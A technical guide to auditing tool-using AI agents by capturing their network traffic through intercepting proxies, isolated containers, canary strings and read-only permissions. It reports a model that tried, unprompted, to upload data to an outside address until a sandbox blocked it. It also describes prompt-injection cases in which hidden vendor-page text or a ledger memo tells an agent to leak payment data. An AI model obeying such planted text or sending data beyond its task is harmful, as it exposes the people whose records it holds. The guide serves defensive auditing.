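# Auditing tool-using AI agents by monitoring network traffic and starting with read-only actions

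## What a tool-using agent sends and receives, and where it can be observed

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool may query a database, fetch a web page, edit a file or send a message. Each call sends data out, such as a search term, an account number or sometimes a whole document, and brings data back. The user typically sees only the final answer and perhaps a line noting that a tool ran. Auditing the agent means recording the data exchanged from outside the agent and comparing the record with what the agent should have sent. The auditor monitors the agent's network traffic, mainly with an intercepting proxy, which decrypts web traffic, keeps a copy and passes it on. The agent starts with only read-only actions and gets wider permissions step by step as evidence comes in.

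In a hypothetical example, a small company's accounts office uses an AI invoice assistant. It looks up vendors in an online business directory, reads payment records from a hosted accounting service, and fetches web pages. The company may later let it send e-mail through a third-party program.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a clerk asks an agent, "Have we paid Harrow Paper for invoice 4417?" The question goes to the harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness sends the question to the model provider in a request that also includes any standing instructions and each tool's name, plain-language description, and argument schema. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run `get_payments` with a vendor name and an invoice number.

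At that point no request has reached the accounting service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model in a new request. The model may then output another tool call, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

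The new request contains the conversation so far plus the tool's output, so if `get_payments` returns forty payments in response to a question about one, all forty go to the model provider, whether or not the final answer mentions them. The model receives the tool's schema and result, but not its code. If `get_payments` also copied each query to an analytics firm, the conversation would not show this, and the agent would give a wrong answer if an auditor asked what it had sent.

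The accounting tools come from a tool server, a program, often by a third party, that offers tools to an agent. Harness and tool server need a common format for their messages, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created, is a widely used one. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` message to get the tool definitions and a `tools/call` message to run a tool. For the clerk's question, leaving out the bookkeeping fields, the call would look like this:

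```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_payments",
    "arguments": { "vendor": "Harrow Paper", "invoice": "4417" }
  }
}
```

The reply carries text or other content and a flag for errors, and the harness hands it to the model.

The server can receive data beyond a call's original arguments. It may respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's GitHub name in the specification's example, and the harness then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The list of tools may also change over time. The specification recommends but does not require that harnesses show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, to guard against malicious or accidental leaks.

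### Prompt injection

A tool's output is added to the text the model reads, alongside the clerk's question. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a web page, an e-mail or a database field that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a vendor's web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for assistants to add the buyer's recent payments to the address of the next page they fetch. A model that complies will call `fetch_page`, which it is permitted to use, with payment data in the address.

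*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describes a similar case. A nightly agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers, and a memo in one ledger contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case with the processor. The agent has a support tool for legitimate exceptions, so the leak would go to an approved company through an approved tool. Only the content would be wrong, and a check of destinations alone would miss it.

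Tool servers can also be a source of injected text. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns that malicious servers may include hidden instructions. Silverlock seems right that the authoritative record of a model's actions has to come from outside the model, because text that can steer those actions can also steer the model's account of them.

### Four paths for the data

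Where a recorder has to sit depends on the route the data takes, and the invoice assistant can use four.

The most obvious connection is to the model provider. Each round of the loop sends the conversation there from the user's machine, across the user's network. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, a series of blog posts on Anthropic's coding agent, lists the encrypted connections in one short session: eight to Anthropic's model service, three to an MCP server that the tester had configured, one to the web page that the prompt asked for, and one to a Datadog address that collects usage data. The counts mean little in themselves because they come from one person's test of one version, but the Datadog connection is notable because no tool call requested it.

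Data can also go straight from the harness to a web service. In the test, Claude Code's page fetch went from the tester's machine to the target site without passing through Anthropic. The invoice assistant's directory lookups and page fetches take this route. These requests cross the user's network, and some may never leave it. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic* points out that a fetch tool that runs locally can reach a router's admin page or an internal wiki, which Anthropic's machines could not.

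The payment records travel through a local tool server. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the harness launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over its standard input and output, so those messages never cross the network. The server then connects to the accounting service over the network. It may send that service more than the tool call contained, or something else entirely, so an auditor wants to see both the local messages and the network traffic.

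MCP messages have the same meaning when they travel over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web, to a tool server on another machine. If the harness makes that connection itself, the traffic crosses the user's network like any other web request. The announcement of the current revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows such a request with the tool's name in a separate header, so the name is easy to find once the request is decrypted. Monitoring the user's network does not reveal what the remote server then does with the data.

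Finally, the model provider may run a tool on its own machines. If the company switches on the provider's web search to find vendors' sites, one request from the office can set off several searches before the response comes back. With Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response lists each call and its result, but the search traffic never crosses the user's network. Anthropic's *MCP connector* similarly lets Anthropic's service contact a remote MCP server directly, with no MCP client on the user's side. Remote connectors in Claude Desktop also connect from Anthropic's servers, even though the program runs on the user's computer, whereas local MCP servers in its configuration file use the local network.

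An auditor therefore can't tell which path a tool's traffic takes from the tool's name or from where the app runs. Claude Code's `WebFetch` ran on the tester's machine, while the `web_fetch` tool in Anthropic's API runs on Anthropic's servers. The blog series does not establish which route Claude Code's web search takes, and it advises readers to capture the traffic to find out, since the behaviour may depend on version and configuration. Capturing the traffic is sensible for every tool on the list, and more so for tools from other providers, who may route traffic differently.

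### TLS and the intercepting proxy

Most of this web traffic is encrypted between client and server with TLS. When the harness connects, the server presents a certificate, and the harness accepts it only if it is signed by a certificate authority (CA) that the harness trusts. Both sides then encrypt what they exchange, so someone watching the line cannot read the page's path, the headers or the body. The watcher can still see metadata, which includes the network addresses of both ends, the timing and the amount of data sent in each direction. In most configurations it also includes the host name, which the client sends unencrypted at the start of the connection. The lookup that turns the host name into a network address is usually unencrypted too. The Claude Code tester established from metadata alone that page fetches went direct.

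An intercepting proxy reads the contents of encrypted traffic by sitting between the harness and the real server. The harness connects to the proxy as though it were that server. The proxy generates a certificate and signs it with its own CA, which the auditor has configured the harness to trust. It then reads the request, forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection, and handles the response the same way. The server needs no change and receives what looks like an ordinary connection. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic* prints a decrypted page fetch in which the request identifies its sender as Claude Code, with the version number, and lists Markdown ahead of HTML as the preferred format. Every request to the model in the transcript also contains the tester's access key for the model service in plain text, so anyone who obtains the file can run up charges on that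 account.

### Where to watch, and what each place misses

No single place covers all four paths.

| Observation point | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool messages, from the harness's log or a recorder between harness and tool server | Which tool the model called, with which arguments, and what came back; for provider-run tools, whatever the response lists | What a tool did beyond its reply; anything a program did without a tool call |
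| Decrypted web traffic, from an intercepting proxy | Full requests and responses, including credentials | Messages between the harness and a local tool server; programs that bypass the proxy or reject its certificate; traffic that starts on the provider's machines |
| Operating-system events on the agent's machine | Processes, file access and network connections, including those of child processes | The contents of messages and the tool call behind an event; everything on other machines; unrelated programs clutter the record |
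| Encrypted metadata, from the network | Destination, time, size and direction of each connection | What the data was; messages that stay inside the machine; traffic that starts on the provider's machines |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much these gaps matter. It studies controls that check an agent's actions and can refuse them, but a recorder in the same place has the same limits. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a control could cover from each position. A gateway in front of web-based tool servers covers one, and the harness's own permission system covers five. The operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network, could in principle cover 13, though its records contain no tool names or message contents. Five of the routes can be covered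 only from the kernel, including processes that keep running after the tool call has ended.

They then replayed a fixed set of 15 actions, with no language model in the loop, and compared each control's record with that of a separate kernel sensor. With the harness's permissions and a gateway in place, every tool call was checked, but the other eight actions (direct connections, file writes, new processes, access to credentials) took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the one kernel-level control they tested, missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only the kinds of event its makers had built hooks for. The actions exercised only four of the 15 routes, so most of the coverage figures rest on reasoning, not measurement. Even so, the ActPlane result is a good reason not to infer what a product records from where it sits in the system.

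An auditor can record at two or more points and match the entries. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes AgentSight, a Linux monitoring tool that works this way. It captures the agent's traffic with the model to show what the agent intends, captures kernel events to show what it does, and links the two. In the accounts office, a tool message might show a query about invoice 4417 while the decrypted traffic shows the tool server asking the accounting service for the whole year's ledger. Neither record looks alarming alone, but the mismatch would be a lead. A connection with no tool call near it in time would be another.

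### Reading, writing, and why the two halves belong together

A read action is meant to retrieve information without changing the system it addresses. A write action creates, changes or deletes something there, or sends something on someone's behalf. Looking up Harrow Paper, reading its payments and fetching its web page are reads. E-mailing Harrow Paper is a write, even though it changes no record in the accounting service, because the message reaches someone else's mailbox and the sender can't take it back.

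MCP lets tool servers label a tool as read-only with `readOnlyHint`. A tool without the label is cautiously assumed to be one that may modify things, and by default its changes are assumed to be potentially destructive. The post on these annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all of them hints, and harnesses must treat them as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. Because the server supplies the label, an audit should test whether a tool labelled read-only actually is.

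Reads also send data. The hidden request on the vendor's page needed only `fetch_page`, and the payment data left in the URL of an ordinary page request. Read-only access therefore does little to prevent disclosure, but if the restriction holds, it keeps the agent from deleting a vendor, changing a bank account number or mailing a customer before anyone knows how it behaves.

Observation has the opposite weakness, because a capture shows the e-mail only after it has been sent. Silverlock notes that an agent with a database connection and open internet access can read a table and post it to an outside address before controls tuned to human speed have reacted. A person who reads the capture the next morning would react even later. Anthropic advises users of its Research feature, which calls connected tools without asking for approval each time, to disable any tool that can write to outside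 applications.

Read-only access and traffic monitoring therefore complement each other. With writes off, the main remaining risk is that data reaches somebody who should not have it, and traffic records are well suited to catching that. Read-only actions also make it easier to learn how to monitor the agent, because they can be repeated safely. The clerk's question about invoice 4417 can run ten times, with a different recorder switched on each time, without changing the accounts.

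## Preparing the test environment and stating the expected traffic

An auditor first sets up an environment where the agent's network traffic can leave only through the recording point. On an ordinary laptop, the auditor can set the invoice assistant to use an intercepting proxy, but some programs may ignore the setting and connect directly. The capture, the stored record of observed traffic, then looks clean because their traffic is missing. When the proxy is the only exit, those programs can't connect, and the auditor has an error to investigate.

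### Isolating the agent

A virtual machine, a container or a network namespace can provide the isolation. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container shares the host's kernel but gives the programs inside it separate files and network connections. A network namespace, the Linux feature that containers use to separate their network connections, isolates only the network. The Claude Code tester used only a network namespace. A container is easier to rebuild between runs, and a virtual machine makes sense when the auditor doesn't much trust a tool server's code.

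With Docker, a common program for running containers, the auditor can create one network with no outside connection, then attach the proxy both to it and to an ordinary network:

```bash
docker network create --internal agent-net
docker network create outside-net
docker run -d --name recorder --network outside-net PROXY_IMAGE
docker network connect agent-net recorder
docker run --network agent-net \
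  -e HTTP_PROXY=http://recorder:8080 \
  -e HTTPS_PROXY=http://recorder:8080 AGENT_IMAGE
```

The last command puts the agent on the closed network and configures its programs to send web traffic to the recorder. Some programs may ignore this setting, and their connections will fail.

The harness and every local tool server belong inside the container, because a tool server outside it would connect to the accounting service unobserved. Installation steps belong there too. The software-development platform GitLab warns that its agents' setup script runs outside the sandbox (the enclosure that limits what the agent can reach) while the user's live access tokens are present.

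Several smaller gaps are easy to leave open. A name lookup can carry data in the name itself, so the proxy should do the lookups and the container should have no route to an outside name server. A rule that covers only IPv4, the older form of network address, leaves IPv6 open. Services on the host machine may also remain reachable. Ctrl.blog's *systemd application firewalls by example* describes a service that may connect only to its own machine, where a local proxy relays its traffic. The article points out that the service can still connect to any other program listening there. One of those programs might pass data on.

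The recording point should eventually refuse every destination that isn't on the allowlist, a policy called default-deny egress. A list of forbidden hosts would require the auditor to guess where the agent might connect, and agents sometimes invent addresses. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* describes a test in which the AI company Cohere asked an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a security rule. The model unexpectedly tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, but failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route out. Cohere put the rate at less than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same prompt produced an ordinary answer. Cohere sells competing models, but it published the trace and a script for reproducing it. If the rate is roughly right, a few dozen test runs would almost certainly miss the behaviour, but a sandbox with no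 route out would block the upload whenever the model attempted it.

### Test accounts, invented records and canary strings

Next, the auditor opens a test company at the accounting service and fills it with invented records, including Harrow Paper's invoice 4417. A copy of the real ledger with the names changed is unsuitable because amounts, dates and bank details can still identify people. The test also needs its own key for the model provider, with a low spending limit, because the key will appear in the capture. If the test vendors' web pages are hosted on a server the auditor controls, the server's log provides a second record of what reached it.

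Credentials can also stay outside the container. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that can log, change or cancel a sandboxed program's requests and that adds the secret key to them on the way out. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak it. But it can still misuse the account if the proxy adds the key to every request for the right host, whatever the request contains.

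A canary string is a unique invented value that the auditor plants in test data so that its appearance in traffic shows where the data went. Each data source needs a different string so that the auditor can also tell which source the data came from. The note on invoice 4417 might contain `HP7Q4M2XK9`, and the record of a vendor nobody will ask about might contain `LW3T8R6BN5`. The auditor plants other strings in a vendor's web page, a file in the agent's working folder and a file that the task gives the agent no reason to open.

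Strings made only of letters and digits are the safest choice, because web addresses encode many other characters and a later search could miss the altered form. The strings should resemble ordinary reference numbers. The model might treat a value differently if it contains the word "canary", and a filter that hides secrets might remove a value shaped like an access key. Planting a fake key beside a plain string tests for such a filter.

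A canary string can appear in traffic without indicating a leak. The string from invoice 4417 should appear in the harness's requests to the model provider. If the other vendor's string also appears there, `get_payments` has returned more than the question needed. The auditor therefore records where each string is stored and which destinations may receive it.

It is worth putting a marker string in files outside the task, because programs sometimes send them anyway. *AI Agent Governance*, a post by Roy and Narang on Docker's blog, describes how a researcher called Cereblab intercepted traffic from the coding agent Grok Build. Fake secrets planted in a repository (a project's files and their history) appeared in readable form in a background upload. Cereblab later rebuilt the repository from the captured upload and found files that the agent had been told not to read. The model's instructions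 did not keep these files out of the upload, because the program around the model packaged and uploaded them. By Cereblab's account, whole-repository uploads stopped on 13 July 2026, after a server-side change.

### The expected-traffic list

The expected-traffic list states, before the first run, what each tool should send, where and how. The auditor writes it from the tools' schemas and documentation and from the job the agent has to do. A list copied from the first capture would approve whatever the agent happened to do. For the invoice assistant, it could look like this, with placeholder hosts and illustrative sizes:

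| Tool | Destination | Method | Fields sent | Largest plausible size | Credential used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: harness's requests to the model | `model.example` | POST | Instructions, tool definitions, conversation, tool results | 1 MB | Test key for the model provider |
| `find_vendor` | `directory.example` | GET | Vendor name | 4 KB | Test key for the directory |
| `get_payments`, through a local tool server | `accounting.example` | GET | Vendor name, invoice number | 4 KB | Read-only token for the test company |
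| `fetch_page` | `harrow-paper.example` and the other test vendors' sites | GET | Page address without added data | 4 KB | None |
| `send_email` | None: switched off | None | None | 0 | None issued |
| Provider-run web search | None: switched off, since its traffic would bypass the recorder | None | None | 0 | None |
| None: harness's usage data | None: switched off | None | None | 0 | None |

On the web, GET is usually used to request a page and POST to submit data. Some services also use POST for searches, which should be noted in the list. The list should also include a date and the version of each program, because an update can change any row.

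The sizes cover outgoing requests only. A vendor name and ordinary headers take perhaps 1 or 2 KB, so 4 KB leaves some room. The test ledger should be far larger than 4 KB, or a copy of the whole ledger could pass as a lookup. Requests to the model are harder to bound because they grow with every tool result. A ceiling high enough for a long conversation could also hide a smaller file, so the canaries are more useful there. But any sensible ceiling would have exposed the upload in Cereblab's test with a 12 GB repository, where about 5.1 GiB had left before the capture stopped.

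The credential column helps the auditor catch a request that goes to the right host under the wrong account, such as one that uses the clerk's own login to the accounting service. The row for usage data covers connections like Claude Code's to Datadog. An auditor who can't turn such reporting off should list its expected host, fields and size, as for all other expected traffic.

Destinations should be exact host names where possible. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists an optional set of recommended domains for its coding agents, including `gist.github.com` and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. People can publish text on the first and store files under the second, and GitLab warns that the set could be used to take data out. Each extra host also adds the risk that someone takes over a service the agent is allowed to reach.

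### Observing before enforcing

The container's traffic must go through its single exit from the start, but the destination rules can at first log connections rather than block them. The auditor can then see the whole run, including connections that aren't on the list, without a blocked connection interrupting it.

Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for building and running agents, has outbound rules that work this way. They matter for an agent hosted there because its traffic doesn't cross the company's own network. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) sets them up for an invoice agent much like the one here. The policy allows two exact hosts, one for a finance service and one for vendor lookups, and its default action is Deny. It starts in Audit mode, where the developer observes the agent's calls, and blocks unapproved destinations only in Enforced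 mode.

In Imam's example, Foundry doesn't yet refuse unapproved hosts, because the egress mode is still `Audit`. Somebody who skims the file could think it does, because `defaultAction` is set to `Deny` and the wider policy around the network rules has a separate `mode` field set to `Blocking`. Even in Enforced mode, Foundry separately allows connections that its own platform requires.

The policy also has to be attached to the agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains that an agent runs without a content guardrail if its definition omits the policy setting. If the setting is there but names no policy, the agent gets Microsoft's default one. These instructions cover content filtering, but the network rules sit in the same kind of policy, so an agent with a missing or wrong policy name probably runs without them too. The auditor can read the definition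 back from Foundry to see which policy it names, but needs a test request to confirm that the network rules work.

Imam describes the egress controls as a preview that is unsuitable for production and has no service guarantee. As of late November 2026, it isn't clear whether they have left preview. Hollan (2026) announced general availability for other parts of the service, including voice agents, in *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, so the current documentation is worth checking. A company that needs a boundary in production could consider the managed virtual network that Microsoft documents, which restricts what Foundry agents can reach.

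Roy and Narang describe a walkthrough that began with outbound access blocked instead of observing traffic first. It then opened the endpoints needed for the task and inspected the requests that failed, including some for usage data. A blocked request may end the run or change what the agent does next, which hides what it would otherwise have done. Observing first therefore shows more, and it carries little risk with invented records and test accounts. Once the company's own data is involved, blocking should come first because it is safer.

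Observation also gives an early warning of what the controls will break. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that in June 2026, new projects with the default configuration couldn't start agent workflows when the sandbox was active. The sandbox's outbound proxy didn't support WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection that begins as a web request. A longer allowlist would not have helped, but a trial run through the actual proxy would have exposed the problem. The auditor should do such a run before drawing conclusions from an agent that seems to make no connections.

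After the recording run, the auditor compares every destination with the list. If the job needs a host that the auditor forgot to list, the auditor adds a row for it with a dated reason. Any other unlisted host stays off, however harmless it looks. The auditor then switches the rules to enforcement and repeats the same tasks.

### Checking that the set-up works

An empty capture could mean that the agent sent nothing or that the recorder missed everything. The auditor can tell the difference by planting a request that must appear. A blocked destination needs a similar test, with a request that must fail. From a command line inside the agent's container, the checks might be:

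```bash
# Must succeed and appear in full in the capture
curl "https://directory.example/search?q=SETUPCHECK0412"

# Must fail: a working host that is not on the allowlist
curl https://forbidden.example/

# Must fail: an attempt to connect without the proxy
curl --noproxy '*' http://203.0.113.10/
```

If the first request succeeds but the capture shows only an encrypted connection, the recorder isn't decrypting the traffic, often because of a problem with its certificate. If the capture shows nothing, the request bypassed the recorder.

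The second check needs a working server, because a typo or an outage would otherwise look like a successful block. The auditor can send the same request from outside the container, where it must succeed, and check the server's log to confirm that only the outside request arrived. The third check uses the numeric address of a working server, because a failed name lookup could look like a blocked connection. It should be repeated over IPv6 if the machine has it. All three checks should also run from each local tool server's environment if that differs from the harness's.

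Asking the agent to visit the forbidden site is not an adequate test, because a model that declines today may comply after reading an injected instruction. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) asked an agent on Foundry to open a salary file in a storage area the agent had no right to read, and the model declined. Wiggers then tried to read the file directly, and the storage service refused the request. He counts only the second result.

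He also removed the agent's access during a run and tried a read every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded, and refusals began only after 60 seconds. Restoring access took just as long to have an effect. This was one run on one platform, and Microsoft's guidance is to allow up to ten minutes for such changes. A check made right after removing or restoring access can therefore give the wrong result, so the auditor should repeat it until the result settles and record how long that took.

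### Sandboxes that fail open

A control fails open when the program carries on without it after it breaks or can't start. GitLab's sandbox was designed to fail open. It applies only if the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the program that enforces it, is installed, the agent is running on one of GitLab's job-running machines, and the job has the system privileges to create the sandbox. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, the agent by default still runs without the network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. The agent could then do its task perfectly, with a correct allowlist in its configuration, and still reach any host the machine could reach.

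GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" (flows are GitLab's agent workflows). With it on, a job fails rather than running without the sandbox, and individual projects can't override the setting. GitLab acknowledges that the check is limited because it looks for the runtime's command, `srt`, and a project with a custom image or setup script can choose which program has that name. GitLab recommends a firewall on the host machine to restrict jobs that run without the sandbox. This firewall is the better safeguard for an audit because it doesn't depend on anything inside the agent's environment.

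GitLab defends the default because it lets work continue. But under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if a persistent error prevents the service from working out which ones the rules permit. For an audit, stopping is clearly right, since losing an hour to an interrupted test is better than risking a false all-clear from an unprotected one.

Linux has a similar problem. On Ubuntu 24.04, InsiderLLM's tester tried to cut off an agent's network access with systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The services ran as user units, which an ordinary user can start without administrator rights, and the settings meant to block the network let everything through. A separate firewall rule, meant to stop only the agent, refused the last packets of every other user's connections.

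Systemd's developers have described ways such settings can have no effect. *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes* (Poettering, 2022) explains that the rules for network addresses rely on eBPF, a kernel mechanism that Linux reserves for privileged processes, so an ordinary user's systemd has trouble applying them. Another setting, `PrivateNetwork`, puts a service in a network namespace with no outside connection. The systemd manual, quoted in a bug report (McVittie, 2023, *systemd*), warns that some systems can't implement this setting and that services shouldn't rely on it alone for security. According to a reply in systemd-devel's *PrivateNetwork=yes is memory costly*, systemd does without the namespace if the kernel doesn't offer one.

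A bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site, blames a patch in Ubuntu 22.04 for making systemd ignore isolation settings that a service had requested. The tester used a later release, and none of these explanations is established as the cause of that failure. The auditor can detect the failure without knowing its cause by running `ip link` inside the service. Linux Audit explains that when `PrivateNetwork` works, the service has only the local interface, `lo`, so the command should list no other.

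The forbidden request catches all of these failures, provided the auditor sends it from the same environment as the agent before every run. A start script can automate this. It first confirms from outside the environment that the forbidden server is up, then tries to reach it from inside, and launches the agent only if that attempt fails.

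## Decrypting web traffic with an intercepting proxy

Once all the agent's traffic must pass through the recording point, the recorder needs to decrypt it. A common choice is mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy that comes as three programs. `mitmproxy` runs in a terminal, `mitmweb` shows the traffic in a browser, and `mitmdump` runs unattended, which suits repeated tests.

### One intercepted connection

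Suppose the invoice assistant looks up Harrow Paper in the online directory, and its harness has the recorder's address as its proxy setting. By mitmproxy's own account, the connection then goes like this:

1. The harness connects to the proxy and sends `CONNECT directory.example:443`, a request to open a pipe to that host.
2. The proxy answers that the pipe is open, although it hasn't contacted the directory yet.
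3. The harness starts a TLS connection through the supposed pipe and gives the name of the host it wants.
4. The proxy pauses the harness and opens its own TLS connection to the real directory, using the same host name.
5. The directory presents its certificate. The proxy copies the host names into a new certificate and signs it with its own CA.
6. The harness checks the new certificate. The host name matches and the auditor has told the harness to trust this CA, so the harness completes the connection.
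7. The harness sends its request. The proxy decrypts it, records it and sends it on over the second connection. The response returns the same way.

An ordinary proxy would actually open the pipe in step 2 and then relay encrypted data it couldn't read. mitmproxy contacts the real server before finishing the TLS handshake with the harness because it needs to know which names to put in the certificate. A harness may request a numeric address without giving a host name, and one server may hold certificates for many sites.

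The harness never receives the directory's real certificate, so a normal capture can't show whether the harness would have rejected a forged one. The auditor can test this by running the agent through the proxy once before giving it the proxy's CA. Every program should refuse to connect. A program that connects anyway isn't checking certificates properly, and someone else on the network could intercept its traffic in the same way.

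### Choosing a mode

mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* describes several ways to bring traffic to the proxy. The most useful ones for auditing an agent are:

| Mode | How traffic reaches the proxy | When to use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, or explicit | The program follows its proxy setting | First choice for any program that obeys the setting | Misses programs that ignore the setting |
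| Transparent | The network redirects the connections | A program in a container or on another machine ignores the setting | Harder to configure; Linux and macOS only |
| Local capture | The operating system diverts the connections of chosen programs | One program on the auditor's own machine, outside a container | On Linux, needs administrator rights and kernel 6.8 or later |
| WireGuard | The device connects to the proxy through a virtual private network (VPN) | A phone, a virtual machine or another separate device | Limited support for IPv6 |

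The Docker arrangement described earlier uses regular mode, which mitmproxy recommends trying first. If a tool server ignores its proxy setting, the auditor can switch to transparent mode by making the recorder the container's default gateway, the machine to which the container sends all outside traffic. The proxy needs each connection's original destination address, so nothing may rewrite that address before the traffic reaches the proxy.

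In regular mode, the harness gives the proxy a host name and the proxy looks up the address. In transparent mode, the harness must look up the address itself before it can connect, so it needs a name server. This means a program can again leak data by putting it in the host names it looks up. With `--mode dns`, mitmproxy can also act as the name server and record these lookups, but it still forwards them.

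With local capture, the auditor selects a single process by name or number:

```bash
mitmdump --mode local:claude
mitmdump --mode local:claude,python3
```

The first command records traffic only from programs named `claude`, so if Claude Code starts `curl` to download a file, that download won't be in the capture. The second command adds traffic from a tool server written in Python, but it will probably include every other Python program on the machine. Filtering by process number is more precise, but the number changes each time the program starts.

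On Linux, local capture doesn't work for a container unless the container shares the host's network, which would undo the isolation. Local capture is better suited to a desktop application that the auditor can't put in a container. In every mode, the program has to trust the proxy's CA.

### Permission to intercept

Patrick McCanna, who ran the Claude Code test in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, advises readers to intercept only networks and programs they are authorised to inspect, and to stop if in any doubt. Interception works the same way in an audit as in an attack, and an outsider can't tell the two apart. Many company security teams have alerts that trigger when somebody installs such a proxy, so the auditor should warn them beforehand.

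Permission is best given in writing by whoever owns the machine and the accounts, and it should name the programs, the dates and the people who may read the capture. An auditor who owns everything in the test, including the accounts, has little to arrange.

Recording other people's traffic requires more care. If no program is named, local capture intercepts all traffic on the machine, which on a shared computer could include a colleague's webmail. An employer's consent may not cover the employee, or the customer whose message the employee is reading. Laws on interception differ between countries, so the auditor should get legal advice before recording traffic from real staff or customers. Such recording is usually unnecessary. If the clerk's agent did something odd, the auditor can repeat the task in the container with invented records.

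### Making one program trust the proxy

The first time mitmproxy runs, it creates its own CA in `~/.mitmproxy`. The file `mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem` holds only the certificate, which the auditor can copy into the agent's environment. The file `mitmproxy-ca.pem` also holds the private key and should stay with the recorder. According to a forum answer from mitmproxy, anyone with this key can intercept the traffic of anyone who trusts the CA. Having one program trust the CA is therefore safer than having the whole machine trust it.

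McCanna does this with environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. He sets three of them only for the Claude Code process. In the Docker arrangement, they would look like this:

```bash
export HTTPS_PROXY="http://recorder:8080"
export HTTP_PROXY="http://recorder:8080"
export NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS="/audit/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem"
claude
```

The first two repeat the proxy settings from the Docker command, and the third adds the proxy's CA to those the program already trusts.

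McCanna explains that this works because Claude Code is a Node.js program. Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser and reads `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` at startup. He says programs written in Go or Rust ignore that variable and use the system's certificate store.

His explanation was already out of date for the version he tested, 2.1.168. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.113, released on 17 April, replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native program, and Anthropic (2026) confirms that the installed command no longer invokes Node. Node's replacement appears to be Bun, another JavaScript runtime, since Anthropic's *v2.1.181* release notes mention an upgrade to the bundled copy. The variable still works because Claude Code supports it under the old name. A program's language is therefore only a clue to how it handles certificates, and the auditor should check the program's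 documentation and run a test.

Other programs need their own configuration. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives `--cacert` for curl, `--ca-certificate` for wget, and a command that adds the CA to Java's separate store. A tool server written in Java could inherit `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` from the harness and still reject the proxy's certificate. In a container, the easiest approach is to install the CA in the container's system store, which doesn't affect the host, and then configure the programs that don't read that store.

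A shortcut is to turn off certificate checking with `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED`. ironblue considers this in *Intercepting Claude Code CLI for Fun and More Fun* but installs the certificate instead. An auditor should do the same, because with checking off, the program would accept a forged certificate from anybody.

### A worked capture: Claude Code

Decrypted traffic offers a second test of McCanna's finding that Claude Code fetches web pages directly from the user's machine. His script starts `mitmdump`, sends one prompt to Claude Code through it, and saves the decrypted traffic as text. It runs like this:

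```bash
./mitm-capture.sh "Fetch https://example.com with WebFetch and give its title."
grep '^>>> ' mitm.txt
```

The second command lists the outgoing requests. In the full transcript, the page fetch looks like this, with some lines left out:

```
>>> GET https://example.com/
    Accept: text/markdown, text/html, */*
    User-Agent: Claude-User (claude-code/2.1.168; ...)
<<< 200 OK  (example.com)
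```

A fetch by Anthropic's servers would not be in the transcript, so this agrees with McCanna's encrypted metadata. The metadata run didn't use the decrypting proxy, so the proxy setting can't have made the fetch take the direct route.

The site therefore sees the user's own network address. Apart from the page address, none of the headers McCanna prints come from the prompt.

The model calls appear as POST requests to `/v1/messages` on `api.anthropic.com` and carry far more data. C# Corner's *Intercepting and Decoding Claude Code API Calls Using MITM Proxy* reports about 80 KB for a one-sentence question. Besides the usual instructions, tool definitions and conversation, the request contained all of `CLAUDE.md`, a file in which users keep notes for the agent. When the agent was asked to run some tests and fix the failures, successive requests grew from 80 KB to 95, 110 and 130 KB as tool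 results accumulated. If the accounts office kept bank details in such a file, the agent would send them to the model provider with every question.

McCanna found that Claude Code fetches pages directly, but Anthropic still learns which site the agent is about to visit. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, WebFetch first sends the site's host name, and nothing else, to `api.anthropic.com`, which checks it against a safety blocklist. Claude Code remembers the result for five minutes. McCanna doesn't mention the check, and some of the eight connections to Anthropic in his metadata may have carried it.

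The check runs even when a company gets its models through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, and the general switch for nonessential traffic doesn't stop it. A company that chose another provider to avoid sending anything to Anthropic might not expect these requests. The expected-traffic list needs a separate row for them. The setting `skipWebFetchPreflight` turns off the check, but then the blocklist no longer protects the agent.

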